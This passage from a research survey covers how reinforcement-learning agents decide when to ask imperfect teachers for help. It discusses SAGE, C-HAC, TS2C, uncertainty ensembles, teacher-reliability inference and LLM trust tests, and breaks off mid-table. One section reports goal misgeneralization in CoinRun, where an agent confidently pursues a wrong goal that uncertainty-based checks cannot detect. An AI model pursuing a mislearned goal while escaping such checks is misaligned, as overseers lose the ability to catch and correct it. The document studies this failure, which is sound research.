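SAGE's clear success was solving CardMaze, which neither the learner nor the teacher could solve alone. Its other improvements over PPO were small, and on GoToDoor the difference was about as large as the spread between runs. On LavaGap, the learner did worse with the teacher than without it.

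On CardMaze, the learner surprisingly did worse with the rule-based teacher's correct advice than with the vision-language model's. Bonetta and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to a teacher that always gave the same answer. But chance could also explain the result, since two successful runs and one failure would produce the reported mean of 0.663 and standard deviation of 0.574. When they extended training to five million steps, SAGE with the rule-based teacher solved CardMaze in every run and almost always succeeded on FrozenLake, while PPO alone stayed near zero on both.

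Other ways of using the same vision-language model did worse on most tasks. One method learned a reward from the model's preferences between pairs of situations and scored 0.037 on CardMaze. Another had the model give a probability for every action and scored zero. DAgger, in which the teacher labels the states that the learner visits, reached 0.993 on CardMaze with 25,000 calls in 25,000 steps. CardMaze was the only task that both DAgger and SAGE solved, and SAGE made about 13,000 calls in 100,000 steps, about half as many as DAgger.

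### Why a poor player can be a useful teacher

The researchers repeated six of the tasks with Gemma 3 as the teacher. Gemma's own score on EZPoints was −3.4, far below Qwen's 0.175, but the learner reached the maximum of 10 with Gemma's help and scored 0 with Qwen's. Qwen was the better teacher on the three small gridworlds.

A learner needs a reliable teacher, but a model's score for the whole task is a poor measure of reliability because a model can fail the task and still give useful advice. Suppose a model picks the right card in CardMaze 60 per cent of the time. It would get five right in a row only about 8 per cent of the time, so it would usually fail. But if its errors were random, a learner that copied its most common choice in each situation could succeed every time. On FrozenLake, Gemma often suggested sensible moves toward the goal but didn't finish the route.

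### What happens with a bad teacher

Bonetta and colleagues also tested a teacher that suggested random actions. On LavaGap, the learner scored 0 with either the random teacher or Gemma, while PPO without a teacher scored 0.945. The entropy threshold does little to protect the learner from bad advice because the learner asks most at the beginning, when it has no experience to judge the advice by. If it clones a mistake, its entropy falls and it becomes less likely to ask again in similar states.

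This may be what happened on EZPoints with Qwen. The learner made fewer calls there than on any other task, nearly all of them at the start, and never learned to build a correct formula. But the number of calls understates the teacher's influence, because SAGE stores each answer and reuses it when the same state comes up again. This saves money, but it can also turn a chance mistake by the teacher into a systematic one.

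With Confidence-Based Autonomy, an agent keeps asking for help when the teacher's errors are random but stops when they are systematic. If a teacher names different actions at random in similar states, the classifier makes more mistakes in its test, so the agent keeps asking. The same happens if the teacher alternates between two equally good actions, a problem that Chernova and Veloso had already addressed in a 2008 extension, which lets the policy represent such choices explicitly. But a teacher who always wrongly says "left" in cell 4 of the corridor is easy to predict, so the agent soon stops asking and turns around there every time. It has no reward that could reveal the mistake, and any corrections come from the same teacher.

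SAGE's learner at least receives a reward, so it may eventually discover that advice was wrong. But neither system checks an answer before acting on it. An agent needs other evidence to do so, such as how the results it expects from its own action compare with those it expects from the teacher's, or an estimate of the teacher's reliability. That estimate can also help it decide whether asking is worthwhile.

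### When the agent is confident and wrong

An agent that is wrong without being uncertain doesn't ask for help, however good its teacher is. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

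The agent called on an expert program whenever its action probabilities showed uncertainty, measured by entropy and four other metrics. This improved performance, but the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already made the mistake. Asking at random worked significantly better, probably because it spread the requests over the whole level and brought in the expert earlier.

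Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a separate program on the test levels, with the expert available, to choose whether the agent or the expert should act. Given the game's images, this program called on the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. Given only the agent's internal representation of the game, it called on the expert near ledges instead, whether or not there was a coin. This suggests that the agent's network had never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. If so, no measure based on the network's confidence could have detected the problem.

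*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, again with trained agents facing unfamiliar conditions. The methods included thresholds on entropy and on the margin. No method came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more complex methods. Da Silva and colleagues found the opposite, but their agent was still learning the task in which it asked for help. Uncertainty may be more useful for detecting what an agent hasn't practised yet than for detecting what has changed since its training.

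An agent can instead learn from the expert when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated car whose uncertainty stays low when the vehicle ahead suddenly turns right. Later in training, the same measure keeps triggering requests on a bend that the car already handles well. The paper's method trains a second network to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for any action by the agent that differs too much from them. The agent asks for help when this network's output for its intended action is high, even if its policy is confident.

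After 2,000 steps with the expert involved, this agent completed 82 per cent of its test drives, compared with 60 and 58 per cent for two methods based on uncertainty. The expert, itself a trained program, completed 84 per cent. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. Their method treats every large disagreement as the agent's mistake, so a bad expert would make the agent ask for more bad advice.

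Another option is to watch the results of the agent's actions. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate vision-language model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed. The robot hands control to a person if the estimate drops sharply over a short period or fails to rise over a longer one, so it can get help even when it is confidently repeating a grasp that keeps failing.

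In four simulated tasks, this test separated failed attempts from successful ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of at least 0.96 at its best settings. Li and colleagues also used one fixed set of settings on a real robot arm. After two rounds of training on people's corrections, the arm's success rate rose from 65 to 80 per cent at stacking blocks and from 20 to 40 per cent at putting a marker in a cup, though each figure is based on only 20 attempts. The robot asks for help only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it gets help. That delay is acceptable when putting a marker in a cup, but Li and colleagues warn against relying on the method where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

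## Comparing expected results with the teacher's: two driving agents

An agent that learns from reward also learns roughly how much reward to expect. It can therefore estimate whether its own action or the teacher's would lead to a better result, which it couldn't do from a measure of certainty alone. It compares the two actions by their return, the total discounted reward from a given moment on. In cell 4 of the corridor, going right has a return of 1 and going left has a return of 0.81, however often the confused teacher says "left".

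Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The learning agent tries to overtake, but its teacher, a cautious program, would stay behind. If the teacher took over whenever the two disagreed, the car would never overtake. In their method, TS2C, the teacher takes over only if it estimates that its own action would lead to a better result than the agent's by more than a set amount ε.

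Small tolerated losses can add up. Xue and colleagues prove that the shared driving falls short of the teacher's by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10 if ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. In practice, on the driving simulator MetaDrive, their agents did about equally well with good, mediocre and poor teachers, while agents under two earlier intervention rules did much worse with the weaker teachers.

### The probability of doing better

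When it is unclear whether the learner or the teacher would do better, TS2C favors the learner. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method, C-HAC, that favors the teacher's side instead.

In the first stage, a person watches the simulated car and can take over with a steering wheel and pedals. Whenever the person takes over, the agent labels the person's action +1 and its own intended action −1. It learns a human-guided policy from these labels without using reward. Meanwhile, a separate network learns from reward to predict returns. For each state and action, it outputs a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation σ.

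The second stage starts after a minimum number of steps, once the average σ has fallen below a limit and the human-guided policy passes a check that it has learned basic driving. The person leaves. The agent freezes the human-guided policy, makes a copy and improves the copy using reward. At each step, it computes the probability that the improved copy's action will earn more than the human-guided one:

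P = 1 − Φ( (Q_g − Q_r) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²) )

The subscript g marks the human-guided policy and r marks the reward-trained one. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The reward-trained policy acts only if P is above 1 − δ, which is 0.85 with the paper's δ of 0.15.

Suppose the human-guided policy would stay behind the slow vehicle, with a mean return of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, while the reward-trained policy would overtake, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 4. The difference between the two returns has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the probability P that overtaking gives the higher return is Φ(0.8), or 0.79, and the car stays behind. If overtaking had a mean of 26, P would be 0.88 and the car would overtake. With these standard deviations, the reward-trained policy's mean return must be about 5.2 points higher for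 the car to overtake.

Multiplying all rewards by 100 would scale the means and spreads equally and leave P unchanged. This is an advantage over the softmax margin, which changes with the size of the rewards.

However, the formula assumes that the two returns vary independently, although the same traffic affects both. If heavy traffic lowers both returns, their difference varies less than the formula implies. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference in the first example would be 3.6 instead of 5. P would be 0.87, and the car would overtake.

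### C-HAC in simulation and on a campus road

Li and colleagues tested C-HAC on MetaDrive, on roads with roundabouts, junctions, traffic and obstacles. The agent earned reward for progress and speed and lost it for collisions and leaving the road. The first stage took 50,000 steps, or about an hour, and the person drove for 15,000 of them. The second stage took another 950,000 steps.

| | Collisions in training | Return in tests | Collisions per test drive | Drives completed |
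|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-HAC, both stages | 176 | 393 | 0.16 | 91% |
| C-HAC, first stage only | 32 | 353 | 0.31 | 83% |
| DSAC, reward only | 7,440 | 349 | 0.47 | 77% |
| SAC, reward only | 8,860 | 359 | 1.00 | 74% |
| IWR, imitation with human interventions | 49 | 330 | 4.00 | 70% |
| Recorded human driving | – | 378 | 0.39 | 97% |

DSAC and SAC are actor-critic methods that trained for a million steps, the same total as C-HAC. The person's help therefore prevented thousands of collisions. C-HAC also earned more reward and had fewer collisions than the human driver, but it completed fewer drives.

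The ablations, which removed parts of the system, are the best evidence for the confidence test. When the agent switched to learning from reward after the first stage, its performance fell by 70 per cent. When it chose between the two policies by their mean returns alone, equivalent to setting δ to 0.5, performance fell by 50 per cent. With δ at 0.15, performance fell by 20 per cent and the agent had the fewest collisions in training. The stricter threshold therefore made the transition much safer, though it didn't prevent a temporary decline. The study did not compare C-HAC with TS2C, so it can't show whether the teacher or the agent should have control when it is unclear which is better.

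The researchers also trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with an operator who could take over at any time. The vehicle completed the training route. In a test on a second route, it drove around an obstacle and through a busy junction. The researchers report no collision rates or comparisons for the real vehicle, so this part is a demonstration.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the mixed policy can't do much worse than the human-guided one. As printed, however, the bound gives a larger gain for a higher σ_max, an upper limit on the spread of returns. That can't be right, because choosing a looser limit doesn't improve the driving. A weaker claim does hold. If the agent departs from the human-guided policy only where this raises the expected return, and its estimates are correct, it can't do worse overall. But those would have to be estimates of the return when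 the human-guided policy drives from the next step on, whereas the second-stage network estimates the return when the reward-trained policy does.

### Chance and lack of experience

In C-HAC, σ describes how much returns vary. If the true average return is 24 for overtaking and 20 for staying behind, with the spreads above, P will still be 0.79 after ten thousand overtakes. The car will keep staying behind, although the agent has plenty of evidence that overtaking is better on average.

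*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty behind this problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or from what the agent can't see, and more training doesn't remove it. For example, when a building hides part of a junction, even an experienced driver can't know whether a car is coming. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience, as when an agent that has only met normal traffic faces a speeding driver, and it shrinks with training.

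A network that learns the distribution of returns measures the first kind. To measure the second, Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks on different samples of the agent's experience. As in Da Silva and colleagues' method, differences between their estimates indicate a lack of experience.

Two agents each drove a simulated truck across a junction. With sparse traffic and a blocked view, the agent that maximised its average return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8 per cent of episodes. The other agent maximised its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over its worst outcomes, which here were the worst half of its returns. It collided in 0.1 per cent of episodes but took 24 seconds to cross instead of 16.

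CVaR makes the truck slow down because it averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose crossing at once earns 10 points nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, while waiting always earns 7. Crossing averages 8, so an agent that maximises the average would cross. In the worst half of cases, crossing averages (−10 + 4 × 10)/5 = 6, so an agent that maximises CVaR over that half would wait.

In a separate test, the crossing cars drove at up to 25 metres per second, compared with 15 in training, and collisions rose sharply. When the truck tried to stop whenever its networks disagreed too much, collisions fell almost to zero, though more episodes ran out of time. The researchers had placed the truck where nothing blocked its view, so the danger came from its lack of experience with such fast cars.

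### Advice in blocks of several steps

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to decide when an agent should ask for help. The agent learns to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. It controls acceleration and braking, and a separate program steers. The expert is CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program that knows the positions of all vehicles, including those the agent can't see.

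The agent's network has several output heads, each trained on a different part of its experience. Each head predicts a distribution of returns for every action. The agent measures its lack of experience by how much the heads disagree, averaged over all actions. It measures the effect of chance by how much the bad outcomes of its intended action vary. An entropy test uses only the policy's probabilities, so it could miss the danger of an action that the agent strongly prefers.

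The agent asks for advice when either measure exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is a percentile of the values in a moving window of recent steps. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the agent asks when its uncertainty is higher than in 90 per cent of those steps.

The moving percentile solves the problem of units that affected Pradyot's fixed thresholds, but it measures uncertainty only relative to the recent past. Once the agent's uncertainty stops falling, about a tenth of new values will still exceed the 90th percentile, even if the agent has become an excellent driver. The researchers expect requests to become rarer as the agent gains confidence. A moving percentile can't guarantee this, so the method also has an advice budget that limits the share of training in which the agent can get help.

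Each request starts a commitment period, in which the agent follows the expert for several steps, because one step of braking wouldn't show it how to yield to a car and then cross. A cooldown period follows, in which the agent drives by itself and can't ask again. If both periods last five steps, the expert controls at most half of the steps, but for long enough at a time to show part of a manoeuvre.

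C-HAC has no such period and compares the two policies at every step. If P hovers around 0.85, control could pass back and forth while the car is overtaking.

### Leaving the expert early

A fixed commitment period can keep the agent following the expert after the agent has a better plan of its own. One version of the method therefore lets the agent end the period early, using a test adapted from *AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019), a method for learning from several imperfect teachers.

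1. Each head computes the CVaR of the agent's preferred action and of the expert's action.
2. For each action, the agent fits a normal distribution to the values from the different heads.
3. It computes the probability P that its own action has the higher value, with the same formula as C-HAC.
4. It stops following the expert if P is above λρ^t, where t is the number of steps since the commitment began. Since ρ is less than 1, leaving gets easier over time.

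The formula is the same as in C-HAC, but the spread comes from disagreement between heads. P therefore estimates which action is better by this cautious measure, rather than which would do better on one occasion. If the heads' estimates for overtaking and staying behind averaged 24 and 20, with a standard deviation of 1 each, P would be 0.998. As the agent gains experience and the heads converge, even a small real advantage becomes clear, whereas in C-HAC it might never be enough.

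Kurenkov and colleagues used a starting threshold of 0.6 and a decay factor of 0.99. The threshold would therefore fall only to 0.57 after five steps and take 19 steps to drop below 0.5, so the decay would matter little in a five-step commitment but could matter in a twenty-step one.

They introduced commitment because value estimates are poor early in training, and an agent that relied on them at every step would keep switching between teachers. In their experiments, commitment helped a robot arm pick up a cube and sweep one with a hook, but it made no difference when the task was to move a point to the corners of a square. They suggest that commitment matters more when a wrong move can push the object out of place.

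### Results at the junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues trained each agent three times and tested it without the expert at three junctions it had never seen. The table shows results with the CVaR-based measure of disagreement. The last column gives the average reward per episode in full traffic.

| Training | Success, 75% traffic | Success, full traffic | Reward, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% | 0.33 |
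| Commitment and cooldown of 1 step, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% | 0.30 |
| 5 steps each, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% | 0.36 |
| 5 steps each, 50% budget, early stop | 71.4% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| 5 steps each, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% | 0.24 |
| 5 steps each, 75% budget, early stop | 72.1% | 59.3% | 0.34 |

Single steps of advice were no better than having no expert, although the expert's maximum share of control was the same as with five-step periods. This supports the idea that the agent needs to see whole manoeuvres. Longer periods weren't always better, since those of ten steps each gave 69.6 and 59.3 per cent.

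With the 75 per cent budget, the agent got too much advice and did worse than without an expert, probably because it had too little practice at driving alone. Early stopping recovered most of the lost performance. At the 50 per cent budget it made little difference or slightly reduced performance, and no version with early stopping beat the best one without it. Early stopping may therefore have helped mainly by reducing the expert's share of control. A comparison with commitments that ended at random would have shown whether it mattered when they ended.

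The improvements over training without an expert are modest, and the success rates of 73.5 and 67.0 per cent have standard deviations of about five points each. The only baseline was the same kind of return-distribution learner without advice, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with TS2C or C-HAC. The safety benefit is hard to isolate because a failure can be a collision, driving off the road or running out of time.

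A simpler use of uncertainty did at least as well. The researchers had the trained agent brake to a stop whenever the part of its uncertainty due to chance was unusually high. Without an expert, this raised its success rate to 76.1 per cent in the lighter traffic and 67.2 per cent in full traffic.

### When the return estimates are wrong

All these comparisons depend on estimates that are least reliable in states the agent has rarely visited. Suppose a car has rarely encountered a bus pulling out of a stop, and its network treats the bus like any slow vehicle. The network predicts a mean return of 26 for overtaking and 20 for staying behind, with the same spreads as before. P is 0.88, so C-HAC lets the reward-trained policy overtake, even if doing so is dangerous.

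If the estimate is too high and the car then hits the bus, the penalty lowers it. An estimate that is too low can last much longer because, as in Pradyot's Transporter task, the agent rarely tries the action that would correct it. C-HAC's strict threshold partly protects against overestimates but makes underestimates last longer.

C-HAC also uses the same network to train the reward-trained policy and to evaluate it. Training pushes the policy toward actions the network rates highly, including those it overrates. An error in the network can then appear in the comparison as an improvement in driving.

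TS2C partly addresses this by training several value networks and giving the teacher control when their estimates for the agent's action differ widely, whatever the average. In the bus example, this could keep the car in its lane if the estimates differed enough. Hoel and colleagues found that their networks did not reliably flag unfamiliar situations when there were too few networks or when the networks started out too similar. Networks that have all missed the same feature, like the coin in Trinh and colleagues' game, could also give similar but wrong estimates.

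Teaching can also distort the estimates. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains robots with human corrections, points out that a person's rescue can raise the estimated value of the mistake that came before it. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane, a person steers it back, and it reaches its destination. A network trained on the recorded returns counts the successful trip toward the value of drifting, so its estimate may be too high for situations where nobody is there to help.

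A similar problem could arise in CARLA because the expert sees more than the agent. If the expert crosses a junction with a blocked view only when no car is hidden there, its recorded crossings will go well. The agent can't tell that this is why they went well, so it may learn that crossing such junctions is safer than it is. When the expert brakes for a hidden car, the early-stop test may favour the agent's plan to drive on, because the test compares the two actions without information about that car.

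*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses expected returns for a different purpose. Its driving agent is also called SAGE but is unrelated to the system that consults a vision-language model. The agent hands control to an expert for a short period when a learned simulator predicts danger or makes an uncertain prediction. The threshold for handing over drops when the simulator's recent predictions have been poor, so the agent hands over sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.

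The agent uses expected returns only afterwards, to decide how closely to imitate the expert's action. It weights the imitation by e^(Q_expert − Q_agent). If the network wrongly rates the expert's action 2 points below the agent's, the weight is 0.14 and the agent learns little from good advice. A wrong estimate can't prevent the expert's rescue, because the expert still controls the car at the time. On test scenarios with dangerous traffic, this agent collided in 13.2 per cent of drives, compared with 43.8 per cent for SAC.

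### People and programs as teachers

Of these driving agents, only C-HAC learned from a person in the main experiments, and only in its first stage. After that, its teacher was a fixed policy trained on that person's interventions. Only some of the baselines were trained on recorded human driving. The teachers in TS2C and in the driving simulations of Hu and colleagues were trained programs. When the route changed, Hu and colleagues gave the agent a new expert already trained on the new route.

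Bad advice is easy to test when the teachers are programs. Kurenkov and colleagues paired a competent teacher with one that always moved away from the goal, and their agent quickly learned to ignore the second. An advice model might have followed that teacher with high confidence. Their agent could detect the systematic error by comparing the returns it observed.

With a human teacher, the comparison also depends on whether the reward includes everything the person cares about. A driver may stay behind a slow vehicle to spare a nervous passenger. If the reward counts only progress, speed and collisions, C-HAC can become highly confident that overtaking is better. Li and colleagues keep the human-guided policy in the second stage partly because a reward function may not match human preferences, but their test for when to overrule that policy uses only the reward.

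## Estimating how reliable the teacher is

Comparing expected returns tests one piece of advice at a time. An agent can also estimate how reliable the teacher is and revise that estimate as evidence comes in. In Advise, the designer sets the teacher's reliability as a constant, C. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats it as unknown, and the agent has to infer it.

### Unknown states and unknown teachers

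So far, the robot in the corridor has known which cell it was in and where the charging station was. Under partial observability, an agent lacks some of this information. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it with each observation. Asmar and Kochenderfer treat suggestions as observations and add the teacher's type to the state, so the agent has a joint belief about its situation and its teacher.

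Suppose a careful teacher is right 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent, and the robot starts by thinking both equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion that proves right raises the probability that the teacher is careful to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. One that proves wrong lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. A mistake changes the estimate more than a correct suggestion does because a careful teacher rarely makes one. After one mistake, it takes three correct suggestions to bring the probability back above 50 per cent.

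Usually the robot can't tell at once whether a suggestion was right. Suppose it stands in cell 3, doesn't know which end of the corridor has the station, and hears "right". The joint belief changes as follows:

| Teacher | Station | Before | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Right end | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Careful | Left end | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Careless | Right end | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careless | Left end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

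The robot now gives the right end a probability of 0.70, but still considers the teacher equally likely to be careful or careless. If it later finds the station on the right, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability that the teacher is careful becomes 0.45/0.70, the same 64 per cent as before. Keeping a joint belief therefore allows the robot to use a later discovery to judge earlier advice.

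### Five types of suggester

Asmar and Kochenderfer describe a type by a number λ instead of a fixed accuracy. A suggester of type λ names action σ in state s with a probability proportional to

e^(λ·Q(s, σ))

If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 picks among them at random. With λ = 1 it names the best action 67 per cent of the time, and with λ = 5 it almost always does. The agent considers five types of suggester, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

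In this model, teachers make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, which is more realistic than a single accuracy for every state. But λ depends on the size of the rewards, as a softmax temperature does. In cell 4 of the corridor, where the values are 1 and 0.81, a suggester of type 5 would say "right" only 72 per cent of the time. The list also has no type for a teacher who is usually wrong. The agent could at best treat the teacher who mixes up left and right as a random one, whereas Yamagata and colleagues allow C to fall below one half, so their agent can reverse such advice.

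The researchers tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, the agent must catch a moving opponent that it usually can't see. In RockSample, it collects rocks whose quality it can check only with an imperfect sensor. The table gives the average reward per trial in Tag when a simulated suggester gave advice at every step.

| Agent | Suggester with λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
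| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −3.9 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

The agent that inferred the type did about as well as one that knew it. Even the worst of these suggesters helped an agent that gave its advice the right weight, though following that advice blindly was worse than ignoring it. Too much trust did more harm on the larger RockSample problem. With a suggester of type 1, an agent that assumed type 5 earned 15.0, while one that ignored suggestions earned 21.6 and one that inferred the type earned 23.6.

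### When reliability changes

People get tired and sensors wear out, so Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested an agent that assumes the teacher's type has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step.

If the robot assumes that a teacher is always careful or always careless, 20 correct suggestions raise the odds that the teacher is careful to more than 100,000 to 1, and it then takes eight mistakes to bring the odds below even. If the robot allows a 5 per cent chance that the teacher switches type at each step, its confidence that the teacher is careful levels off at around 0.9, and two mistakes bring the odds below even.

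In Tag, when the suggester became worse partway through, the agent that allowed for change soon recovered, while the other trusted the bad advice for longer. But allowing for change also makes an agent forget what it has learned about the suggester. With five suggester types and no new suggestions, its belief returns almost to an even spread across the types within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial. The researchers suggest linking changes of type to events that might cause them, such as a new operator taking over.

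### Paying for a suggestion

Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the agent decide when to get advice. They add an "ask" action, which returns a suggestion but carries a penalty. In Tag, the agent loses a turn while the opponent keeps moving, and in RockSample it loses 1 point. The designer can also limit the number of questions. The agent plans with asking as one of its possible actions, so it asks when it expects the benefit to later decisions to outweigh the penalty.

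In Tag, an agent that assumed type 5 asked a random suggester about 22 questions per trial and scored −15.0, well below the −10.8 of an agent without advice. The agent that inferred a fixed type asked 0.33 questions per trial and scored −11.3. The agent that allowed the type to change asked 5.75 and scored −12.6, because it kept forgetting that the suggester was useless. With a suggester of type 5, the two agents that inferred the type asked about three questions per trial and scored around −7.4.

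This approach can miss good advice. In RockSample, neither agent that inferred the suggester's type ever asked a question, even when the suggester was excellent. Asmar and Kochenderfer call it rational to avoid giving up reward for poor advice, but an agent that assumed type 5 asked this excellent suggester 2.65 questions per trial and earned 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. The agents that inferred the type missed this gain because their initial beliefs led them to expect that a first question would lose more reward than it gained, and they could not correct those beliefs without asking.

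An agent that considers only the current trial may never find out that its adviser is good. Suppose asking a question loses the agent 1 point, a good adviser's answer gains it 3, a bad adviser's gains it nothing, and the agent gives a 25 per cent chance that the adviser is good. The expected gain from one answer is 0.75 points, less than the point lost by asking, so this agent won't ask. But if one answer would reveal the adviser's quality and there were ten more trials, a good adviser would bring a further 20 points net, which makes the first question well worth asking.

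In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) found the same short-sightedness in some language models. They gave seven models 324 simulated tasks with imperfect partners and calculated the best choice at every stage. In 15 tasks, the best first step cost slightly more but revealed how good a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol took that step every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Yet Sonnet readily paid for explicit checks, including many that couldn't change its next decision.

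Telling the models exactly how likely each partner was to be reliable made little difference. Haiku corrected six of eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones. The agent therefore has to work out what an answer would change, as well as know how reliable its partner is.

Showing that an agent asks at the right moments is also hard. The method in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* made about 80 calls to a language model over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. On one of two tasks, it did slightly better than an agent that never asked, while always asking was worse than never asking. But a simple schedule that made the same number of calls early in each episode did about as well. The experiment therefore supports asking rarely but doesn't show whether the method's choice of moments helped.

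### Advisers who state their own uncertainty

A teacher can also tell the agent how much to trust each piece of advice. Dagenais and David (2025) tested this in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, using a 12-by-12 Frozen Lake map where a fifth of the cells were holes. Before learning began, an adviser rated some cells from −2 (a hole) to +2 (the goal).

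Each rating becomes an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief that the cell is good, disbelief, and uncertainty u. The rating determines how the remaining 1 − u is divided between belief and disbelief. A rating of +2 with an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0. With the same uncertainty, a rating of 0 gives a belief and a disbelief of 0.25 each.

The agent then combines this opinion with its probability of moving into the cell. Dagenais and David use a general rule for merging opinions, but they treat the agent's own policy as having no uncertainty. In that case, the rule simply multiplies the odds of the move by

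(1 − disbelief) / (1 − belief)

An untrained agent with four actions gives each a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The rating above doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 0.4, or 0.35 after the agent rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1. In Advise, a single "right" from a teacher with a C of 2/3 would also double the odds. If the uncertainty were 0.2, the rating would multiply the odds by 5, as would a C of 0.83. A stated uncertainty therefore works like a value of C that can differ from one piece of advice to the next.

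The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 10,000 episodes, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, it succeeded 698 times.

| Uncertainty | Program rating every cell | Person rating 10% of cells | Person rating 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

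Dagenais and David report that advice helped significantly at uncertainties up to 0.4 but not from 0.6 upward. The lack of significance at 0.6 is hard to reconcile with their averages. With 30 runs and totals that can only lie between 0 and 10,000, the difference between averages of 5,094 and 698 should be significant in a standard test, however much the runs varied. The advice probably still helped at 0.6, though less than at lower uncertainties.

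The experiment also gives little evidence on whether people can judge their own uncertainty. The researchers set u themselves, and the only human adviser was one of the authors, who could see the whole map. So u determined how much weight the agent gave to well-informed advice, and the agent predictably learned less when it gave that advice less weight.

A confident but wrong adviser would be a much harder test. If an adviser rates a safe cell −2 with no uncertainty, the formula reduces the probability of entering it to zero. Dagenais and David suggest calculating uncertainty from something measurable, such as the distance between the adviser and the cell. This avoids relying on advisers' confidence, but assumes they know most about what is near them.

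### A teacher who knows where it has practised

Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, let the teacher decide when to speak. Their teacher is a program that has itself had only a little training. Under policy reuse, it would advise with the same probability ψ everywhere. Instead, Torrey and Taylor measure its confidence in a state by counting how often its Q-values there have changed. They calculate the student's confidence in the same way. With c_T for the teacher's count and c_S for the student's, the probability of giving advice is

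min(1 − c_S/(c_T + d), ψ)

The teacher gives no advice in states where its count is zero. With a larger d, it advises for longer. If d is 0 and the teacher has a count of 50, it advises a student with a count of 10 up to 80 per cent of the time, and stops when the student's count reaches 50.

Counting changes to a cell's value is better than counting visits to the cell. A robot that has reached the charging station once may have wandered through every cell, but only the value in cell 4 has changed, so it would advise only there. After a second, direct run, it would also advise in cell 3. However, a high count doesn't mean the teacher has learned the right thing. The formula also uses the student's count, although Torrey and Taylor otherwise assume that neither agent has access to the other's internal state.

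Torrey and Taylor trained teachers for only 20 episodes and averaged the results over 100 pairs. In a maze, students learned about as fast as under ordinary policy reuse, with about a hundredth of the advice. In mountain car, students learned significantly faster. Torrey and Taylor suggest that mountain car may have a few critical decisions where it matters more whether the teacher knows the answer.

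### Choosing among several teachers

With several teachers, an agent can compare their records. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, found that a student with five teachers chose the one with the smallest goal reward 93 per cent of the time. All five were Q-learning programs trained to reach the same corner of a grid, each with its own rewards:

| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for each other step |
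|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 |

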